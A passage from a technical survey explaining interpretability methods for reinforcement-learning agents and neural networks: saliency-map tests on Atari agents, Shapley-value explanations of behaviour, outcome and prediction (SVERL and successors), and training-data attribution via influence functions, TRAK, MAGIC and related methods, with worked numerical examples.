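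Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it harmed none of the agents. Changing the brick colour thus confirmed a weakness that the maps had suggested but the agents' scores had not shown.

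A second experiment added another, worthless ball to Pong. Relevance maps showed that agents still gave it some weight, and in controlled trials, agents that could reach only one of the two balls sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

The main results also held with other saliency methods, including plain gradients. The approach needs someone to label the objects in advance, and it has trouble with properties that belong to no single object, such as distance or speed.

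### What a map can establish alone

Each score in a blur or masking map measures how much a network's output changes when one part of a frame is hidden in a particular way. A high score can refute a claim about what the agent uses. For example, if the hint pixels are bright, the agent's choice does not depend on the ball alone. A dark area is weaker evidence, because the agent may get the same information elsewhere.

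Testing claims about how an agent responds to tunnels, enemies or scores requires changing the game itself. Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or masking changes the pixels but usually not the state of the game, and often produces a frame that the game would never draw. To test whether an agent recognises tunnels, an experimenter should move the tunnel and keep everything else the same. The change also has to be narrow, because teleporting the player, for example, alters its distance from every enemy at once, which makes it hard to tell which change the agent was responding to.

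Claims about what an agent is trying to do are even harder to test with saliency maps. In CoinRun's usual levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that simply runs right behave the same way. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. A heat map could not highlight the goal of running right because no patch of the screen corresponds to it.

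## Shapley values for an agent's actions, returns and value estimates

A saliency map can show that hiding the ball changes an agent's action scores or its value estimate. Neither result says how many points the agent would lose if it could not see the ball. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier work had overlooked this question. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), divides credit among state features, the numbers that describe what an agent observes. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues separated three things that such credit could explain:

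- **Behaviour:** the probability that the agent takes a particular action in a state.
- **Outcome:** the return that the agent can actually expect from that state.
- **Prediction:** an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

Their example is a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign gives the direction and distance to the destination. The car turns right because the sign points right, so the direction affects its behaviour. Turning left would take it to the destination by a route of the same length, so the direction does not affect the outcome. The car ignores the distance, but an observer could use it to predict how long the journey will take.

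### Three payoffs

A Shapley value averages marginal contributions, so each target needs a payoff for every subset C of the features. Let s be the state to explain and π the agent's policy. Take all the states s′ that have the same values as s for the features in C, and weight each by how often the agent visits it. The payoffs are then:

- Behaviour: b(C) = the average of π(a | s′), the probability of action a, over these states.
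- Outcome: o(C) = the expected return from s if the agent chooses its action according to b(C) whenever it is in s, and follows π everywhere else.
- Prediction: p(C) = the average of the value estimate V̂(s′) over these states.

For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, the average action replaces the action probability. Only the outcome payoff measures what happens when the agent acts with less information.

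### Why explaining the value function does not explain performance

A value function estimates how well an agent will do, but its Shapley values don't measure each feature's importance to the agent's performance. Beechey and colleagues show this with a grid two squares wide. The agent starts in the bottom row, and two moves north take it to a goal in the top row. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching a goal. The agent moves north from every square.

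1. The return is 8 from either bottom square and 9 from either middle square. The agent visits all four equally often, so with no features known the predicted return is 8.5.
2. In the bottom left square, revealing the row, y, lowers the prediction to 8. The marginal contribution of y is −0.5.
3. Revealing the column, x, first leaves the prediction at 8.5. Revealing y then lowers it to 8, so the contribution of y is again −0.5, and this is its Shapley value.
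4. If we hide y from the agent instead, it still moves north and its return is still 8. The contribution of y to performance is zero.

The first three steps hide y from the estimator but not from the agent. Every return in the averages comes from an agent that sees both coordinates, so the calculation cannot show whether the agent would perform worse without one of them.

The opposite error occurs in tic-tac-toe. Against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so every state has a value of zero and all nine squares get a prediction score of zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a line, those two squares get the highest outcome scores, because the agent has to see them to block the third.

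These examples are extreme, because one has a constant policy and the other has a constant value function. But the two kinds of score also differed persistently in a randomly generated grid with 80 open squares.

*BXRL* (2026) points out that outcome scores measure only how useful a feature is for making decisions, so a feature that is central to the environment's dynamics can score zero. In the grid above, y determines how far the agent is from the goal, but its outcome score is zero because the agent doesn't need to know it.

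### One gridworld, three sets of scores

In another of their grids, squares 2, 3 and 4 form a column leading north to the goal. Square 1 is left of square 2, and the agent cannot move north from it. The agent starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability, moves east from square 1 and moves north from the others. It never visits a fifth square. With the same rewards as before, the returns from squares 1 to 4 are 6, 7, 8 and 9. The agent spends 1/7 of its time in square 1 and 2/7 in each of the others.

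Suppose the agent is in square 2 and knows only y. It could be in square 1 or square 2, and square 2 is twice as likely, so it moves north with probability 2/3 and east with probability 1/3. Moving east from square 2 wastes a move. The agent needs 1.5 attempts on average to leave the square, which reduces its expected return from 7 to 6.5. These are all the payoffs for square 2:

| Features known | Probability of moving north | Expected return | Predicted return |
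|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 6.83 | 7.71 |
| x only | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| y only | 0.67 | 6.5 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The outcome score for x is the average of its two marginal contributions, 7 − 6.83 and 7 − 6.5, or 0.33. The same calculation gives the other scores. The behaviour scores are for the action the agent takes, which is east in square 1 and north in square 2.

| Square and feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
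|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1, x | +0.76 | +4.00 | −1.19 |
| Square 1, y | +0.10 | +2.00 | −0.52 |
| Square 2, x | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Square 2, y | −0.10 | −0.17 | −1.02 |

In square 2, x matters more than y to behaviour and outcome, but y matters over three times as much as x to the predicted return. Knowing y alone makes the agent more likely to go the wrong way. It also lowers the predicted return, but that is because the bottom row is furthest from the goal.

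In square 1, x ranks above y for all three targets, but the sizes and signs of the scores differ. The score for x is eight times the score for y on behaviour, but only twice on outcome. Both coordinates help the agent act well, but they lower the prediction because they show that the agent has a long way to go.

One feature can also contribute more than another to an agent's behaviour without contributing more to its return. In one square of a third grid, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst action more likely.

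Each of these scores describes one state. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour and prediction scores always average to zero over the states an agent visits, so the average is not a useful global explanation of either. For a global outcome score, they hid features in every state at once. In the grid with the table above, this gave x a score of 1.43 and y 0.64.

Even when the target is clear, people can explain a wrong score convincingly. The 2023 paper reported that y contributed more than x to the return of an agent driving a taxi. It explained that knowing y stops the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which carries a 10-point penalty. Two years later, the same researchers reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores.

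### Which target did earlier studies explain?

Researchers had applied the SHAP software to agents for several years before SVERL. Beechey and colleagues grouped these studies by what they explained and found that none explained outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues (2020 and 2021) used SHAP to explain the returns predicted by the value function of an agent for emergency control of power systems. Schreiber and colleagues (2021) did the same for an agent that controls traffic signals. Rizzo and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of score to explain a traffic-signal controller's behaviour, by attributing the probabilities of its actions. A high score in Schreiber and colleagues' study means that a feature, such as the length of a queue, changes the predicted return. It does not show that the controller responds to the feature, or that the feature affects the return the controller actually obtains.

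Most of the other studies explained the action that a policy chose, for example in lever manipulation by a robot (Remman and colleagues, 2022), automatic docking (Løver and colleagues, 2021) and path planning for drones (He and colleagues, 2021). This approach makes sense for continuous actions, but not for discrete actions whose numbers are only labels. If "left" is action 1 and "right" is action 3, their average is action 2, which might be "fire". Explaining the action probabilities instead avoids this problem.

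These studies also used SHAP's marginal values, whereas SVERL's main version is conditional and uses only states that the agent visits.

### Is an agent with hidden features still the same agent?

A trained policy requires every feature as input, so the method invents an agent that acts on only some of them. One could object that the invented agent's losses don't describe the real one. The objection is serious, because two agents that behave identically in normal use can get different explanations. In the road sign example, suppose two cars both turn right when they can read the whole sign. When the direction is hidden, car A turns at random, while car B infers the direction from the distance. For turning right, car A's scores are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, and car B's are 0.25 for each.

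The best reply is that SVERL's invented agent is the closest possible imitation of the real one. Among all policies g that see only the features in C, the policy b(C) minimises

E[(π(a | s) − g(a | s_C))²]

where s_C stands for the visible features and the average is over the states the agent visits. This follows from the fact that an average is the best guess under squared error. The remaining gap between b(C) and π therefore measures how much someone would need the hidden features to reproduce the agent's behaviour. The calculation works for any policy, good or bad, and requires no retraining of the agent. The outcome payoff also limits the change to one state, so what happens elsewhere still reflects the original policy.

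We find this convincing as an account of what information the agent's behaviour depends on, but less convincing as an account of what its network uses. On the route in the example, a sign reading 10 miles always points right, so SVERL gives distance a score of 0.25 even for car A, which ignores distance. This is the usual drawback of conditional Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values would avoid it, but only by using signs that do not exist.

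The imitation can also misrepresent how an agent would act without full information. In square 1 of the grid above, an agent that knows neither coordinate tries to move north with probability 6/7 on every attempt, and needs seven attempts on average to leave. An agent with a memory might notice that it had not moved.

Another option is to train the agent to act with features hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) did this for Connect Four, but limited how many features they hid to keep training stable. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses one network, built to handle missing features, both to choose actions and to supply the payoffs for Shapley values. This largely answers the objection, because the agent being explained already has a policy for partial information, but it doesn't help with agents already trained in the ordinary way. In tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, the method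 explained expected return more accurately. It also explains how uncertain the return is, separating uncertainty due to missing features from randomness in the environment.

### The cost of exact scores, and an approximation

With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each payoff is an average over the states. Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so one explanation can involve 65,536 subsets and more than 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues treat this as about the limit for exact calculation. Shapley values for outcomes are even harder to compute, because every pair of a state and a subset defines a new policy with its own return to estimate.

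Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to do this work. Their method, FastSVERL, has two main steps for behaviour:

1. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Many states look the same once masked, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is b(C).
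2. A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once, using the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP.

For outcomes, another network estimates the return for any choice of state and visible features.

They checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, which is good, but an error just under this limit would still put scores off by nearly 0.1 typically, about the size of y's behaviour scores in the gridworld. Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate.

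Larger versions of the game had up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training still converged, after about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second when explaining behaviour. This shows that the method can run at that size, but its answers can't be checked because nobody can calculate the exact scores. A low training loss for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first.

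A variant omits the first network and uses the action probability from a single randomly drawn state that matches the visible features. This is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small game, the variant halved the total training time and was about as accurate as training on exact payoffs. Both versions need a good sample of the states the agent visits. Beechey and Şimşek also tried using old experience from the agent's training. Reweighting it reduced the error, but fresh data was still more accurate.

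### From scores to a readable policy

SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, tries to turn Shapley values for individual states into a description of the whole policy. It calculates a list of Shapley values for each state, groups similar lists into one cluster per action, and finds states on the boundary between clusters. A linear regression fitted to these states then gives a formula for when the agent switches actions. The original method worked on simple control tasks with two actions.

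Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to Atari games. With many actions, a boundary state may be close to several clusters, so they label it with the action the original policy would take there. They then fit decision trees and regressions to the labelled states. *ReShap* (2026) also addresses settings with many features and actions.

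The results show why a readable policy needs checking against the original. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression chose the same action as the original agent in 82.9% of states but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree slightly outscored the original agent but agreed with it in only 54.7% of states, so it is a doubtful explanation of the agent's policy, even if it may be a good policy itself.

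The rules are also hard to understand. Qian and Zhao compress each set of frames into 16 unnamed numbers, so one tree starts by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173. A person can follow that rule to an action without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

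## Explaining by training examples: similar cases, prototypes and influence

Feature attribution credits parts of the input. Explanations by training examples point to past data instead, and people use the phrase for three different things:

- **Similar cases** are the training examples whose activations in some layer lie closest to those of the input.
- **Prototypes** are a few examples that represent a whole dataset.
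- **Influential examples** are those whose removal from the training data would change the output.

Of similarity, prototypes and influence, only influence is a claim about what caused the output. The three can select different training examples, even for a very small model. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model predicts their average, 4. For a new case with the value 4, the most similar training example is 3. The best single prototype is 2, which has close neighbours on both sides. The most influential example is 10, because without it the prediction would fall to 2. Removing 3, the most similar example, would change the prediction least, from 4 to about 4.33.

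### Similar cases and prototypes

To find similar cases, software runs every training example through the network once, stores the activations and looks for those nearest to the activations for the input being explained. The matches can show what the network treats as alike but, like ProtoPNet's similarity scores, they don't show that training on those examples mattered. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on fictitious facts and tested whether various methods could find the documents it had learned them from. Similarity of final-layer activations did poorly in every setting.

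MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, chooses prototypes by comparing distributions. It needs a similarity function k(x, y), which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. For data points xᵢ and prototypes zⱼ, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is given by

MMD² = average k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 2 × average k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + average k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The method repeatedly adds the prototype that lowers this most. It then looks for "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. These are the points where the following difference is furthest from zero:

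w(x) = average k(x, xᵢ) − average k(x, zⱼ)

With the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|) and one prototype, the method picks 2 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. A number's average similarity to the data differs from its similarity to the prototype by 0.01 at 1 and 3, but by 0.25 at 10. The method therefore picks 10 as the criticism, which shows readers a value they would not expect from the prototype alone.

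Here the criticism is also the most influential example, but only by coincidence, because MMD-critic uses the data and not the model. If the model predicted the median, 2.5, removing any one of the four numbers would change the prediction by 0.5, so 10 would be no more influential than the others.

### Leaving one example out

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples, and θ̂₋z the parameters that training would give without example z. The leave-one-out influence of z is the change in some output when θ̂₋z replaces θ̂. Measuring it for every example takes n further training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a cheaper approximation from statistics to deep learning:

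1. Give z a little extra weight ε, so that θ(ε) minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/n removes z.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
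4. Follow this slope in a straight line to ε = −1/n, which gives θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes by about (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

For the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the loss is ½(θ − z)² and H is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated effect of removing it is −6/4 = −1.5. The true effect is −2. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples, when only three remain. With 50,000 examples, the same error would be one part in 50,000. The error grows when many examples are removed at once. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the average by 2.5, but their estimated effects add up to −1.25.

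The main obstacle in a real network is the Hessian, which has about 460 billion entries for the 680,000 parameters of the Breakout network. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes two approximations. LiSSA approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient by repeated small corrections, often thousands. EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, which for the Breakout network's largest layer would have 2,592 and 256 rows instead of 663,552. Both methods usually use damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H to make sure that an inverse exists.

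### Five other scores

**TracIn** follows training instead of inverting a Hessian. At a series of saved checkpoints θₜ, it multiplies the learning rate ηₜ by the dot product of two gradients, and adds up the results:

Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z_test, θₜ)

A training step on z moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on z, so each term estimates how much such a step lowered the test loss. TracIn requires computing one gradient per example per checkpoint. It does not account for how later steps can amplify or undo the effect of earlier ones.

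**Representer points**, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, split a score exactly among the training examples, but only through the last layer. Let hᵢ be the activations that enter this layer for training example i. If the last layer's training included a penalty λ‖w‖² on its weights and reached a point of zero gradient, the score for an input x is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ · h(x), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ)

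An example contributes a lot if its activations resemble those of x and the gradient of its own loss with respect to the score is still large. Computing the contributions takes one pass over the data, plus refitting the last layer if necessary. This method improves on plain similarity, but it does not predict the effect of removing an example, because removal would also change the other examples' weights and the earlier layers.

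**Data Shapley** assigns Shapley values to training examples by treating them as the players and the performance of a model trained on a set of them as that set's payoff. Two copies of a crucial example share the credit, although removing only one may change almost nothing. Computing each payoff requires a training run, so even estimating the values from random orderings of the examples takes a lot of compute. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes a later version, In-Run Data Shapley, which approximates the values with a Taylor expansion inside a single backward pass.

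**Datamodels** predict a model's output from which examples were in its training set. Researchers train many models on random subsets, record their outputs, and fit a linear regression in which example i adds βᵢ to the prediction if it is in the subset. The fit typically requires thousands of training runs or more, but predicting the output for a new subset then takes very little compute.

**TRAK** avoids most of that training. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, and applies the influence formula to the resulting small model. It usually averages over k trained networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) notes that this requires computing k gradients for every training and test example and storing the compressed gradients.

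### Fragile estimates, or a different question?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for networks of different sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on the architecture, the test example and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

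The derivation shows why this might happen. Step 2 assumes that training reached a minimum, and step 3 assumes that the Hessian has an inverse. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Some of the apparent fragility may also come from the tests, as Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

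Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions, as computed for deep networks, are poor estimates of the effect of retraining but good estimates of the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes what happens if we start from the trained network and cancel one example's contribution to the loss, while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to what they were.

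In the example of the average, cancelling the contribution of 10 means minimising

½(θ − 4)² + ½λ(θ − 4)² − ¼ × ½(θ − 10)²

The first term keeps the predictions close, the second keeps the parameter close, and the third cancels the 10. Without damping (λ = 0), the minimum is at 2, the same as retraining. With λ = 1, it is at 3.14, a change of −0.86. The damped influence estimate, −0.75, is much closer to this change than to the −2 from retraining.

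If this reply is right, influence functions still measure how sensitive a trained network is to an example, which may be enough for finding mislabelled data. But they don't show what the network would have done if it had been trained without the example.

### One dataset, many possible networks

Another problem with retraining is that two runs on identical data give different networks, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore ask how removing an example would shift the distribution of outputs over training runs, whether in its mean, variance or overall shape.

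The training examples that most affect a model's average prediction can differ from those that most affect how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression task, removing one data point moved the average prediction most. Removing another moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A score based on averages would have missed the second point.

On this view, the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining is partly due to noise. If removing an example shifted the mean output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, it would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. A handful of runs would therefore give little evidence of whether the influence estimate was right.

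Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for influence functions, based on unrolled differentiation. This method differentiates through every step of a training run to find how the final parameters depend on an example's weight. They prove that its result converges to the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat, if the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles into a local minimum. This assumption is much weaker than requiring a single global minimum. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the unrolled result and the influence function rose to about 0.9 late in training. However, large language models seldom train for long enough to settle into a minimum.

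### Errors along the training path

Methods that follow the training run do not assume that it has converged, but they have errors of their own. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied a formula for the effect of leaving z out of a single training step s:

ηₛ ∇L(z_test, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁)] ∇L(z, θₛ)

The square bracket describes how all the later steps transform the initial change, which is the part that TracIn leaves out.

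They sort the errors into three groups: a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, errors from approximating curved relationships with straight lines, and small effects such as rounding. The worst mismatch is in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, which averages past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted effects and those measured by repeating the training, before and after the researchers corrected the formula for AdamW.

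| Network | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped everywhere, but the learning rate mattered about as much. Large steps move the network further from the point where a linear approximation is accurate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of training. Predictions were nearly perfect for examples from the last few steps, even at high learning rates.

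### How well the best methods predict retraining

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random subset of the training data, often 1%, retrain, and record the loss on a test example. They also predict that loss by adding up the scores of the removed examples. They repeat this for many subsets and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

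The score measures whether the estimated effects are in the right order, not whether they are the right size. If influence functions are used to estimate how removing each number changes the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, they score exactly 1, although every estimate is a quarter too small. Good results on random subsets also don't guarantee good results on a subset chosen for its high influence scores.

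Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, has the best results so far. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that it measures influence on one particular network, and then computes the unrolled derivative exactly. With 1% of the data removed, it scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while the better of TRAK and EK-FAC scored 0.25. For fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than chance.

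MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the whole of training for each output it explains, and each pass takes three to five times as long as the training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share passes between outputs. On a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters, using a separate pass for each of 500 test examples gave a score of 0.995, while sharing 100 passes among them gave 0.55.

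Training from scratch is much harder to trace. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and arithmetic.

| What MAGIC had to explain | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| 100 steps of training, model with 152 million parameters | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| All 30,518 steps, model with 86 million parameters | 0.17 to 0.22 |

In the full run, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, which causes an overflow because ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers can only reach about 10³⁸. Limiting the derivative's size prevented the overflow but did not make the predictions accurate.

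Even the accurate scores applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old one (0.09 at most). Across these runs, however, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When all the worked examples were deleted partway through training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The worked examples shared the test's format, which probably accounts for part of this difference. Claims about a type of training data therefore seem safer than claims about a single document.

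### Tracing facts in language models

Researchers have computed influence functions for language models with 52 billion parameters, but checking the results by retraining such a model hundreds of times is impractical. In many studies, they instead check whether high-scoring documents contain the relevant information.

Yu and colleagues' fictitious facts make this test unusually clean, because the model, Qwen3.5-4B, could have learned them only from the documents supplied. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one taught each fact, but when 50 did, it found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC found 45%. A simple search for matching words did well throughout.

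Part of the failure comes from the loss. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p, so the gradient almost vanishes for words that the model has learned well, including those that state the fact. Removing this factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor also helped in a test with real retraining, where deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced factual accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% under the usual loss.

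Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then looked at cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the grammatical pattern in "there are few cars". For facts, at most 35% of these sentences mentioned both of the things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In one Wikipedia-trained model, 66% mentioned just one of them.

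This could mean that the scores are wrong, but a sentence that mentions only Paris may have helped the model answer "Paris". Removing the sentences that supported a fact, including many that mentioned only one of the two names, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models evidently drew on other text as well. A document can influence an answer without containing it, and a search for relevant documents cannot detect that kind of influence.

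## Tracing an agent's behaviour to its experience

The Breakout agent's policy shapes its later training data, so removing one moment from its training can mean two things. **Replay** repeats the rest of the training on the experience the original agent recorded. **Fresh collection** lets the altered agent keep playing and learn from the new experience it collects.

### What a training log can reveal

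Replay is easier, because it needs only the log of one training run. But *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that it can miss an effect completely. The proof uses a learner with a single parameter θ:

1. The learner's first experience leaves θ at 0. Without that experience, θ would be −1.
2. The environment then returns 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γθ)), and 0 otherwise. The constant γ measures how strongly the environment responds to the learner.
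3. The learner sets θ to the number it received, and this is the final result.

When θ is 0, the environment returns 1 half the time whatever γ is, so ordinary training logs look the same for every γ. Replay keeps the second number fixed, so it shows no effect from the first experience. If that experience is removed and new data is collected, the average result changes from 0.5 to 0.12 when γ is 2, or to 0.88 when γ is −2, and no analysis of the logs could tell these two cases apart.

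Logs can be enough if the learner affects its later data only through its actions and we know the probability of each action. Breakout meets the first condition because the game responds to the joystick, not to the network's parameters. We could then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered agent was to take the same actions. But the proof assumes we know how probable every continuation was, and one training run gives us only one. The weights would also probably become too uneven to be useful over millions of actions.

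Replay and fresh collection can give effects in opposite directions. In another example from the same paper, a learner chooses between two levers that nearly always give a reward. It pulls lever A, receives a reward and becomes more likely to pull A again. Under replay, the second pull stays fixed, and giving the first reward more weight slightly lowers the final probability of choosing A, because the learning rule makes smaller corrections in favour of a lever that is already likely. Under fresh collection, the learner chooses again, so the extra weight leads it to pull A more often, earn more rewards from A and end up more likely to choose it. The two methods give the same direction when the learning rate is small and the policy keeps a reasonable probability of pulling each lever.

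### Agents that learn from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded data and collects none of its own, so replay and fresh collection give the same result. Researchers often use this approach in healthcare, where they can't let an untested policy choose patients' treatments.

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, studied a related problem: estimating how well one policy would do from data gathered under another. Their data consist of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The influence of transition j is the change in the estimated value v̂ when they remove it:

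Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂

The method flags a transition if its influence is more than 5% of the value estimate v̂ in either direction. The main estimator values an action by averaging over similar recorded transitions, so influence can be calculated exactly. A transition tends to have a large influence if few others resemble it and it leads to unusual returns.

Their tests on a cancer simulator, where they could calculate the true value, show how a doctor might use the flags.

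| Flagged transitions | Error in the estimate | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | The estimate seems reliable |
| A chain ending where no similar case exists | 38% | The data cannot evaluate this policy |
| Several typical responses to treatment | 8% | A doctor could confirm the estimate |
| Several extreme outliers | 23% | A doctor could reject the estimate |

They then evaluated a policy on records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Six of the 6,863 transitions exceeded the influence threshold. One of them had an influence of 29% and began with a sudden low blood-pressure reading. The patient was alert and had received no treatment, so an intensive-care doctor judged the reading to be either an error or a harmless dip. When the researchers replaced it with the last normal value, the transition was no longer influential. Another flagged transition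 came from a treatment that the hospital had apparently logged one time step late.

These scores explain an estimate of a policy's value, not the policy's choices. They also depend on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same simulated data, the set of five most influential trajectories was different for each one.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, did explain an offline agent's choices. Their method has three steps:

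1. Encode each recorded trajectory as a list of numbers, and group similar trajectories into clusters.
2. Retrain the agent once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out.
3. To explain an action, find the retrained agents that choose differently in the same state, and credit the action to the cluster that they never saw.

If several clusters qualify equally, the method picks the one whose removal least changes an encoding of the whole dataset. Working with clusters keeps the number of training runs small, but the method cannot identify which trajectory in a cluster mattered. A changed action in a single retrained agent is also weak evidence, because two training runs on identical data can produce different policies.

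In a test with a simple navigation task, Deshmukh and colleagues found that people wrongly attributed the agent's decisions 30% of the time, and concluded that people need tools like theirs. However, they counted the method's own attributions as the right answers. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work. They partly confirmed that trajectories in a cluster share high-level patterns, and that trajectories far from a state can influence the decision there. They could not support the claim that people correctly identify the influential trajectories, because the original experiment was too limited.

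### Influence within one round of training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training both game-playing agents and language models, works in rounds. In each round, the agent fills a buffer with experience from its current policy, trains on it, and then discards it. The data therefore stay fixed while the agent trains on them. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu and colleagues use this to avoid the problem of the agent continually collecting new data, by asking only how the records in one buffer affected that round's update.

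Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the agent's estimate Â of the action's advantage. The researchers measure a record's influence on one of two targets:

- **Action:** log π(a | s), the log probability of a chosen action in a chosen state. This suits questions such as why the agent became more likely to move left.
- **Return:** the average of log π(a | s) × Â(s, a) over the records in the buffer. It rises when the policy favours actions that did better than expected. The actual return would be a more natural target, but it is noisy and depends on which states the policy visits.

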